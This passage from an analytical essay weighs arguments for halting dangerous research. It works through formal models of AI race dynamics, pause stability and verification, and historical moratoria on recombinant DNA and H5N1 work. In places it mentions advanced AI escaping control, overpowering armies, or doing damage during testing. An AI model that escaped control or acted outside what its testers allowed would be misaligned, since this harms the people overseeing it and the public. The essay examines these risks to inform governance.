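All this is a much stronger argument against steering science than against stopping part of it, which Polanyi thought possible. His example was Soviet genetics, which the authorities had stopped for 25 years. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. A supporter of a halt could accept this. Neighbouring fields might suffer from the lack of findings in the halted field, but that harm varies from field to field and can be weighed against the danger of continuing.

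Polanyi also left aside the large amount of work in industrial and government laboratories. According to Fehér, Polanyi distinguished sharply between pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, and applied science, which serves practical ends. His argument therefore offers little protection to a company developing a product. He also did not think scientists should work on whatever they liked. He approved of the pressure scientific opinion puts on them, and observed that few laboratories would accept a student of extrasensory perception.

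A related argument is that research should continue because nobody can foresee which of it will turn out to be useful, so any halt may prevent benefits no one has thought of. Neither Polanyi nor Bertrand Russell could name a technical use for the theory of relativity when asked to on a BBC panel in January 1945, months before the United States exploded an atomic bomb.

The story is awkward for the defence because the use that nobody on the panel foresaw was a weapon. Harms are as hard to predict as benefits. Stich's own example is the study of restriction enzymes, which cut DNA. Biologists considered the field dull and unimportant until the enzymes proved essential to recombinant DNA. He reasoned that a government would have to curtail all of molecular biology to be sure of preventing dangerous genetic knowledge.

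That is a good argument against halting basic research over what it might lead to, but it weakens as the work gets closer to a product. In January 1945, Russell may not have seen a use for relativity, but the engineers at Los Alamos knew they were building a bomb.

### Is knowledge neutral?

Many scientists have instead defended research by arguing that knowledge is neither good nor bad and that only the people who use it can do wrong, so society should control the uses and leave the research alone. A writer in the *Virginia Quarterly Review* guessed that many scientists still believed knowledge was neutral, although the physicists Leo Szilard and Hans Bethe and the chemist Linus Pauling had rejected the idea.

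In *An Inquiry Into Inquiry* (1976), the molecular biologist Sinsheimer called the argument that society should control the use of discoveries rather than the research itself "very largely a cop-out". He thought that society usually has neither the means nor the will to keep a discovery out of use, because people quickly adopt anything that gives pleasure, makes money or seems to strengthen national defence. He also wasn't sure he would like to live under the controls needed to prevent that. On his view, if society can't restrain the use of a discovery, it has to consider restraining the research.

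In *The Presumptions of Science*, Sinsheimer (1978) asked whether some knowledge could be disastrous at one stage of a society's development and harmless later. He preferred to call such knowledge "inopportune" rather than "forbidden". This is an argument for pausing or pacing research more than for relinquishing it, and in an earlier essay he had said that restraint could mean "guidance and pacing, not eternal prohibition".

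Sinsheimer named four kinds of research he thought would do more harm than good at the time: attempts to contact extraterrestrial civilisations, easier ways of separating isotopes, a simple method of choosing a child's sex, and indiscriminate research on ageing. Half a century later, his record is mixed. Efficient centrifuges did make bombs easier to build, as Pakistan showed. Parents in China and India did skew the sex ratio, but mainly through ultrasound scans and abortion, so halting research on choosing a child's sex would have missed the main cause. Other people regard the long youth he questioned as one of the best things science could provide. Sinsheimer conceded that we may not be wise enough to know which knowledge we don't want.

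Stich thought this kind of pessimism unwarranted. He argued that if knowledge has good and bad uses, the sensible course is to prevent the bad ones, and he denied that people do whatever technology allows. Breeders' methods would work on humans, for instance, yet societies don't breed people like cattle. But several governments have sterilised people by force in the name of eugenics, which weakens his example. India also had limited success in controlling use when it outlawed prenatal sex tests in 1994, since many parents went on using them. Whether controlling use is enough therefore depends on the particular technology and institutions, and can't be settled by arguing that knowledge is neutral.

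In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The information might be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or just an idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Drawing attention to information that is already published can also be hazardous, because it saves a malicious reader the trouble of searching for it. These hazards come from the spread of knowledge, so the remedy may be to keep a result secret rather than halt the research.

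The philosopher Michael Dummett allowed for this remedy in *Ought Research to be Unrestricted?*. He argued that scientists have to communicate with one another or progress suffers, but that freedom of inquiry doesn't in itself include a freedom to tell the public. Albert Einstein set a more demanding standard in *On Freedom*, where he argued that scientific progress requires unrestricted communication of all results. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes, including mistakes about safety.

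### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy wanted to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies and the search for some kinds of knowledge. In his 2000 essay, he worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves. He also worried that a few people could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, because these technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, wouldn't need rare materials or large factories. He didn't think secrecy or defences would be enough, and in a passage that Matthijs Maas quotes in Verfassungsblog, he called relinquishment "the only realistic alternative I see".

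The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that giving up whole fields would mean giving up the cures they could produce, and that only a totalitarian state could enforce it. He argued that the least responsible people would continue the work in secret. He did accept giving up some narrow capabilities, such as machines designed to replicate in the wild.

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use technology, objected that Joy had predicted how technology would change but assumed that society would not. Laws, markets and protests would also develop, as they had against genetically modified food. This objection weakens Joy's forecast but supports his proposal, because a society that can resist a technology may also be able to relinquish it.

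Maas considers Joy's account of the risks outdated in some ways. He points out that even people who care most about the distant future usually want someone to build advanced AI eventually, since safe AI could protect humanity from other catastrophes. They would have reason to relinquish it permanently if they thought the chance of making it safe was astronomically small, and reason to delay it if they were pessimistic but less extreme.

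### Where research ends and deployment begins

A rule that restricts only deployment makes moral sense when someone has to take a further decision before anyone gets hurt. Editing an embryo in a dish can't harm a future child unless a clinic implants it. The state can license the clinic, and the doctor who goes ahead is responsible for doing so. (People who think that the embryo itself has rights will object to the research anyway.)

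With an enhanced virus there may be no second decision. A virologist who wants to know whether a strain of bird flu could spread through the air between mammals may try to make one that does. If the attempt succeeds, the virus exists and could escape by accident. Stich was reassured by the assumption that an altered bacterium was unlikely to be both harmful and good at competing in nature, but here the experimenter is trying to produce a dangerous virus that spreads well.

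AI training is similar in some ways. Developers can't be sure what a new model will be able to do until they have trained it, and by then it exists. Before any public release, thieves may copy the model, the company's own staff may use it, and a model that can operate computers may do damage during a test. Stopping before release still reduces the risk, because a model in a well-guarded data centre is safer than one that anybody can download. But a rule that applies only at release doesn't address the earlier dangers.

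Publication can also remove the gap between research and use. If a paper contains everything a skilled reader needs to make a weapon, the author can't control how it is used. Someone still has to choose to misuse it, but thousands of people might, and regulators have no clinic to license. When a company publishes the full set of numbers that make up an AI model, anyone with suitable computers can use the model.

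### What the law protects

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commits states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research" and gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. Article 4 lets a state limit these rights by law to promote the general welfare, as long as the limits are compatible with the nature of the rights. The Covenant therefore permits some halts but requires a justification for them. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it.

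Germany's protection is stronger. Article 5(3) of its Basic Law declares that research "shall be free", and the clause that allows ordinary laws to limit free speech does not apply to it. Only another constitutional value, such as human life or dignity, can justify a restriction. In practice, this still leaves considerable room for restrictions. German law makes it a crime to create human embryos for research, and in 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld controls on genetic engineering.

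The American Constitution doesn't mention research. The First Amendment strongly protects scientists when they publish, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether an experiment counts as speech. In the 1970s the legal scholar John Robertson argued that experiments should be protected, because a government that prevents the experiment also prevents the publication. But in 1968 the Court had held that the government could punish a man for burning his draft card in protest, because its purpose was to run the draft and not to suppress his message. By that reasoning, courts would probably uphold a law against making a virus that might escape. They would be much less likely to uphold a law against a study whose conclusions legislators feared, which is the kind of research that worried Kitcher.

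### What a year of delay costs

The remaining argument against halts is that some people will die waiting for a technology that would have saved them, and that those who halted the work are responsible for these deaths. This argument is close to decisive for a safe and effective vaccine, but it is harder to apply to a technology that might also kill on a vast scale.

A simple calculation shows what has to be compared. Let $D$ be the number of people who die each year, $f$ the share of those deaths that the technology would prevent, and $N$ the world's population. Suppose a year's delay reduces the chance that the technology kills everyone by $\Delta p$. The delay then saves more lives than it costs when

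$$\Delta p > \frac{fD}{N}.$$

Of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, about 170,000 die each day, or 62 million a year. Even if the technology prevented all of those deaths from its first day, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than 0.76 percentage points. If the technology prevented a tenth of them, the cut would need to exceed only 0.076 points.

Some people reject this kind of sum because they think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Stich sympathised, but he couldn't see how to apply the principle. If research is the normal course of events, a ban harms the patients whom the research would have saved. If the normal course is for nobody to do the research, a ban fails to save those patients but doesn't harm them, whereas the research harms its victims. Without an account of what counts as normal, either side can accuse the other of causing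 deaths.

The sum treats every death alike. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life instead and reaches a very different result. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. With medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, he estimates, they would have about 1,400. If $x$ is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it now increases average life expectancy when

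$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If life expectancy would rise only to 60 years, the limit drops to 33%.

This compares building it now with never building it. In a second model, Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The risk starts at $p_0$ and falls at a continuous rate $r$, while people die at a yearly rate $m_0$ before superintelligence (1/40) and $m_1$ after it (1/1400). The best time to wait is

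$$t^{*}=\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1},$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With a starting risk of 50%, it gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The longest waits are warranted when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting does little good when the research is very slow and needn't last long when it is fast.

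Bostrom adds that caring less about distant years and being reluctant to gamble with one's life generally favour a later launch, while the prospect of a much better life favours an earlier one. In his analysis, the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from speed than the young and comfortable, so giving priority to the worst off favours a shorter wait. Like some participants in the 2023 debate on pausing, he also expects safety research to go faster once the finished system is available. He therefore recommends moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment, for months or a few years, depending on how it does in safety tests.

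One of his simplifications makes waiting look more harmful than it is. A yearly death rate of 1/40 implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die this year. At the actual death rate, the 9.4-year wait in the table would become 20 years, with a 6% risk at launch. The best answer is between 9.4 and 20 years, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages.

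In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes the more basic objection that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, although Bostrom's earlier work made the survival of future generations central. Bostrom explained in the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned to cover that perspective too, but had left it for later work that "might never get done". One reply in the discussion of the paper was that concern for existing people may be one part of a more complex ethics, and that it is useful to study the parts separately.

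The omission greatly changes the result. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) compares the danger of launching with the danger that something else destroys humanity during the wait. If the only aim is to avoid extinction, ordinary deaths don't enter the calculation. Suppose other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk from superintelligence again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best wait is then about 38 years, by which time the risk from superintelligence is below 1%. Binder was still surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and warned that it would be rational for selfish people to accept larger risks.

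Häggström also thinks that Bostrom has misjudged what living people want. He thinks most people wouldn't accept a 95% chance, or even a 1% chance, of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk. Bostrom also allows the risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. Under his first formula, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then be justified, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Few people would accept that trade, so a gain in average life expectancy can't be enough to justify the risk.

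Bostrom doesn't claim that his models settle policy. He lists ways a badly designed pause could do harm, such as pushing work into military programmes or less careful countries, or turning from a short moratorium into a permanent one. He finds a pause by the leading developer alone most attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. This kind of pause requires that a finished system be safe to keep and study in the laboratory, which people who fear the training itself doubt. It would also be short, since Bostrom estimates the current lead at a few months.

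## Formal models of restraint among rivals

A theorist models a race formally by specifying what each rival wants, knows and can do, then working out how each would behave. The model shows which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true, so the percentages and dates below are not forecasts. Such models still bear on the claim that nobody can stop a technology, because people who make that claim usually have in mind a rough model in which each rival gains by continuing no matter what the others do, so they all continue. Whether that reasoning holds depends on the stakes.

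### Many independent decisions

Suppose that any one of $N$ laboratories could carry out a dangerous experiment, and that each goes ahead with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If $p$ is 10%, the chance is 41% for five laboratories and 88% for twenty.

A harmful project can go ahead even if every laboratory means well, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each agent estimates, with some random error, how much good a project would do for everyone, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, because the most optimistic agent decides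 for everyone. The authors call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other settlers could have done so, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm".

The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block a project. For example, a single laboratory could block a worldwide halt that requires every laboratory's consent.

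Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can pool their evidence, or each can discount its own estimate because its choice matters only if everyone else was more pessimistic. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, makes the related point that people wrongly take the curse to be a flaw in collective action by any kind of agent. Agents can also keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act, by obeying existing laws, holding a vote or, if they can't communicate, imagining how a vote would go. Voting makes a large difference. If each of five laboratories has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring the experiment, the chance that a majority do is below 1%.

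It matters who gets to vote. A vote among those able to run the experiment leaves out everyone who never acquired the means because they thought the experiment too dangerous. For AI, the voters would be the companies that had already chosen to build it.

The simple formula also assumes that the laboratories make unrelated mistakes, but in practice they read the same papers and hire one another's staff. If all five always reached the same judgement, the chance of a mistaken experiment would be 10% instead of 41%, and a vote among them would not lower it further.

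The main objection is that much progress seems to have come from people who defied their peers, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote on the leak among officials with access to them. The post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars were once so deferential that the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Neither answer settles the historical question, but a good record for whistle-blowers is weak evidence about experiments whose results nobody can undo.

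### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

So far all the agents have wanted the same thing, but rivals also want to win. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, consider two countries developing AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each can work at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. The country that finishes first receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of finishing first falls from 50% to $x$. If either accelerates, both lose $c$, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

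A country whose rival keeps to the normal pace therefore gains by accelerating if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c.$$

Suppose that $A$ is 10, $B$ is 2 and $x$ is 25%, so the left side is 2. If the cost $c$ is 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with the row country's payoff first:

| Cost of 1 | Rival keeps normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep normal pace | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Accelerate | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

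Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 5, though they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 3, the payoffs change:

| Cost of 3 | Rival keeps normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep normal pace | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Accelerate | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now each country prefers to keep the normal pace if it expects its rival to do the same, and to accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. It has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither country gains by changing course alone.

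In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back has little effect unless something, such as a penalty, changes the payoffs. In a trust dilemma, the rivals only have to convince each other that they will hold back. How hard that is depends on the payoffs. With a cost of 3, for example, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 67% likely to do the same.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It assigns each side a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a side does better by holding back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will too. The payoffs are invented, so how much trust a real agreement would need is unknown.

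Their argument doesn't depend on the exact payoffs. States have reason to race only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if the advantage is that large, a state about to lose may attack first, a system that escapes control will be stronger than any army, and the few people controlling it could overthrow their own government. The danger therefore grows with the prize, which is a good reason not to assume that the prize is huge and the risk modest. Still, Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so they haven't shown that the danger outweighs the prize.

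A 2026 post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, contains a simple test. Let a safe victory be worth $W$, let a catastrophe be as bad as $-D$, and let the outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence be worth 0. Building alone is then worse than mutual restraint if the probability of catastrophe is above

$$\frac{W}{W+D}.$$

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%. If the two are equally large, it is 50%. The formula leaves out the harm of losing to a rival because it compares building alone with nobody building. Fear of losing therefore can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise how much trust a state needs before it will hold back.

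The post quotes two opponents of this view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects an intense race between the United States and China, thinks any arms control agreement would be unstable because one side could too easily break out and reach superintelligence. Hunter Ash objects that nuclear deterrence is a bad comparison, since a country that loses the race can't retaliate. Ash is right about retaliation, but a trust dilemma doesn't require it, because each state already prefers not to build if the other doesn't.

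The weaker point in the post's argument is that it requires both states to see the risk the same way. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% is in a prisoner's dilemma even if its rival puts the risk at 20%, and the rival has reason to distrust that government. With many states, the most optimistic one matters most, as in the unilateralist's curse.

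Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating later. AI weakens that threat because the game may end once somebody wins. Abraham and colleagues therefore let the countries earn smaller returns each round until the technology arrives. Restraint is harder to sustain when the technology is more likely to arrive soon. With the first table's payoffs, and if each country chooses a pace and sticks to it, a 10% chance of arrival in each round means that mutual restraint is stable when it earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 1 more. Root (2026), also for RAND, adds risks that build up over time in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

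### A race in which teams cut safety

Much of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to everyone else, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

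If no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, every team chooses

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or full safety if that number is above 1. With $\mu=1$ and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero.

Knowing more about capabilities raises the risk of disaster. For two teams with $\mu=2$ and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is zero if neither knows any team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that doesn't know its position has less reason to take risks, while a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This complicates arms control, because inspectors who check whether a rival is keeping an agreement may also reveal how close it is to winning. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make agreements harder to reach.

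Their model offers little insight into a halt, because no team can choose one. Even a team that takes every precaution is trying to build the AI. The model also doesn't allow for a disaster worse than defeat by a bitter enemy, because both outcomes have a payoff of 0 when enmity is at its maximum.

### When would a state prefer to pause?

Roussel and colleagues drop that limit on how bad a disaster can be. They consider a leading state and a lagging one, each of which either races or pauses. Four quantities determine the result:

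- The capability gap, which affects each state's chance of winning.
- The winner's advantage $W$, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything.
- The cost $C$ of losing control of a superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty $\sigma$, which makes the outcome depend less on the gap.

A state that races improves its chance of winning, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses causes none. If $P_r$ is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, a state whose rival is pausing should pause too when

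$$C \geq \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1-e^{-0.15/\sigma}\right)P_r-1.$$

When the rival is racing, the condition is usually much harder to meet:

$$C \geq \frac{0.85\,W}{0.15}\left(e^{0.15/\sigma}-1\right)P_r-1.$$

These thresholds produce four situations. The examples below use a winner-takes-all race ($W=1$) with low uncertainty ($\sigma=0.1$).

| Situation | Stable outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, $C$ below 1.6 |
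| Trust | Both pause or both race | Equal states, $C$ between 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal states, $C$ above 8.9 |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Leader has an 88% chance of winning, $C$ between 1.4 and 3.6 |

Subversion arises because a strong leader can be careful and still probably win, whereas a laggard has little hope of winning unless it cuts corners.

These results all depend on $C$, the cost of losing control. If $C$ has no upper limit, some value will always be high enough to make pausing rational, so the paper's main conclusion is almost one of its assumptions. The size of the threshold is more informative. Between equal states, a mutual pause is stable once catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, even in a winner-takes-all race.

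The most serious objection to that figure is that a "pause" in this model doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. When both states pause, one of them still wins, safely, so pausing is closer to very careful pacing than to a moratorium. The threshold is higher if a mutual pause means nobody builds superintelligence and a state racing alone is sure to win. It rises from 1.6 to 2.3 if states rate the present world halfway between winning and losing, and to 5.7 if they think the present world is no better than losing.

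The 15% risk is also a judgement. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes of this severity. Lowering the risk to 1% raises the threshold for equal states only to 3.8. The rise is this small because the formulas tie the speed a racer gains to the risk it takes. If a state could gain a lot of speed for little extra risk, racing would be much more tempting.

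The paper describes $\sigma$ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But one state always wins in its formulas, so $\sigma$ measures uncertainty about who will win. Doubling $\sigma$ to 0.2 lowers the threshold for equal states to 0.8, but this isn't evidence that doubting that superintelligence is possible would encourage a pause. The model also treats each state as a single actor that decides once, and gives both states the same $C$. The paper acknowledges that elections, a third competitor or different beliefs about the danger could change the result.

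They argue that governments and the public increasingly fear a loss of control, and that a stable pause may therefore be closer than people think. Their evidence, mostly polls, expert statements and new safety institutes, shows concern but not how governments weigh a catastrophe against a victory.

### How long could an agreement last?

States that prefer a mutual pause still have to worry about cheating, and the danger of cheating can change while the pause is under way. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower whose progress comes partly from its own research and partly from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it closes the gap. When the follower's own research speed is constant, it catches up after

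$$T^*=\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months, where $G$ is the gap in capability, $a$ is the follower's own speed and $\delta$ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. In Gan's full example, where research also speeds up over time, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from copying. It needs 12 months to catch a halted leader.

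Now suppose that both countries agree to pause but continue their safety research. Gan assigns each country these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that discovers a rival's secret advance in time can restart its own programme, which reduces the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. Cheating then stops being worthwhile if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32%. A 32% chance doesn't guarantee safety, however, because 68% of attempts to cheat would still succeed.

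The response window is the time a country has to answer a secret advance. When the follower makes the advance, Gan sets the window equal to the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any delay in restarting. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more to work with and catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months after two years, even though the visible gap in capability hasn't changed. A requirement to detect cheating within ten months would therefore be adequate at first but too slow a year later.

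As the window shrinks, the countries have to monitor more intensively to keep the chance of timely discovery at 32%. Each will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from cooperating, which is 1.5 before that expense. At the assumed price, monitoring becomes too expensive once the window falls below 6.9 months. That happens at month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. Other assumptions give other dates:

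| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

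Matched safety research helps because it makes a kept agreement safer and so more valuable to both countries. The figure of 31.8 months for cheaper monitoring is the point after which too little of the pause remains for the follower to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart, not a point at which cooperation fails.

The window shrinks only because computing power grows. An agreement that also stopped that growth would keep the window from shrinking, but it would have to cover chip production as well as AI development. Gan assumes countries can buy monitoring at a fixed price and does not specify how inspectors would do it.

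The same model shows how one country could increase the world's risk by slowing down alone. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. If the leader obeys a monthly ceiling on risk while the follower races, the leader's own programme becomes safer, but the global chance of a catastrophe rises to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when its systems are most capable. This gives the follower, which learns about safety half as fast, time to run a programme almost as advanced alongside the leader's.

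The result depends on when the leader pauses. If it pauses for 12 months at the beginning and does safety research meanwhile, the global chance of catastrophe falls to 29%, though the leader uses up its whole lead. All these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes. If the follower also has to complete its programme, the chance of catastrophe is 94% with the early pause and 99% in a race.

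Gan calls the inputs illustrative. Several come from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader develops at full speed. The payoffs that countries assign to survival and control are not based on evidence. Gan also counts being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, although the leader in the example would restart on schedule and still finish first.

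The dates are sensitive to these choices. The payoffs that give month 18.9 are for a much safer race than the one in the scenario. With the scenario's risks, cooperation is worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing again would be so deadly that the leader would rather let its rival cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, cooperation lasts only until month 0.1, because avoiding a race is then worth less. But the window shrinks in every case Gan tried in which countries had any time to respond.

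## Case histories of halted research

Theorists like Gan have to guess how rivals would behave during a pause. Since 1974, scientists and governments have stopped research or tried to, and five of these attempts are well documented. The same questions apply to each: what stopped, who stopped it, how long the halt lasted, what ended it, who kept working, and whether it delayed the capability. The answer to the last question is always partly a guess.

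### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and two colleagues joined the DNA of a monkey virus to genes from a gut bacterium. Other biologists soon learned to use bacteria to copy DNA from almost any organism. Some of them feared that the inserted DNA might make a harmless microbe resist antibiotics, produce a toxin or cause cancer. After scientists discussed these fears at a conference in June 1973, Berg led a US National Academy of Sciences committee to decide what to do.

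The committee published its answer as a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It asked for a temporary moratorium only on the most dangerous experiments, as the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* explains. Researchers would stop giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance and stop adding DNA from animal viruses. Other recombinant DNA work continued. In November 1974, with the moratorium in force, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method.

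The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met with lawyers, officials and journalists at the Asilomar conference centre in California, and most of them agreed to resume the work under strict safety rules. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that they had little data and that some of the best-known participants objected loudly. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the meeting led to the guidelines issued in 1976 by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

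Both Berg and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describe the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected any laboratories, so this means only that no violation came to light, and Berg was hardly a neutral witness. The claim is still believable because the field was small and academic scientists work to publish. Anyone who had done a forbidden experiment could not have published it without revealing that they had broken the moratorium.

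The moratorium probably delayed the technology by months at most. Berg says useful products took longer to arrive than scientists predicted in 1975, but he attributes this to the unexpected difficulty of manipulating genes. The company Genentech got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, only four years after the letter. The guidelines were a bigger obstacle than the moratorium. In 1978, a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to fly to a British military laboratory that was secure enough to satisfy the rules. Genentech avoided the strictest requirements by building its gene chemically.

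Nearly everyone now thinks the fears about recombinant DNA were mistaken. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and NIH relaxed its guidelines over the years. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and reduces paperwork for low-risk work. The scientists of 1974 couldn't have known how the evidence would turn out, and they gave up very little to find out, so the moratorium wasn't necessarily a mistake.

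### Viruses that could become more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details for fear that terrorists would use them, but reversed that recommendation in March 2012.

In January 2012, 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, declared a voluntary moratorium on experiments that would make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days to explain the benefits of the work and give governments time to review their rules, but the moratorium lasted a year. It helped that the field was small. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, said only four or five groups had been doing this kind of work, according to Science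 News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends*.

The moratorium did not cover publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's full paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the findings that had started the argument became available worldwide while the researchers were still observing the moratorium.

The researchers who had declared the moratorium ended it themselves in a letter of 23 January 2013, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). They wrote that they had met their aims in some countries and were close in others. The United States hadn't finished its rules, so Kawaoka, who depended on NIH money, had to wait. Fouchier restarted the part of his work that NIH didn't fund, and asked reporters whether the Americans would have waited for the Netherlands.

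The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because no independent party had weighed the risks against the benefits. An editorial in *Nature* agreed that such an assessment was still missing. The virologists had set their own condition for resuming and decided themselves whether they had met it.

#### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

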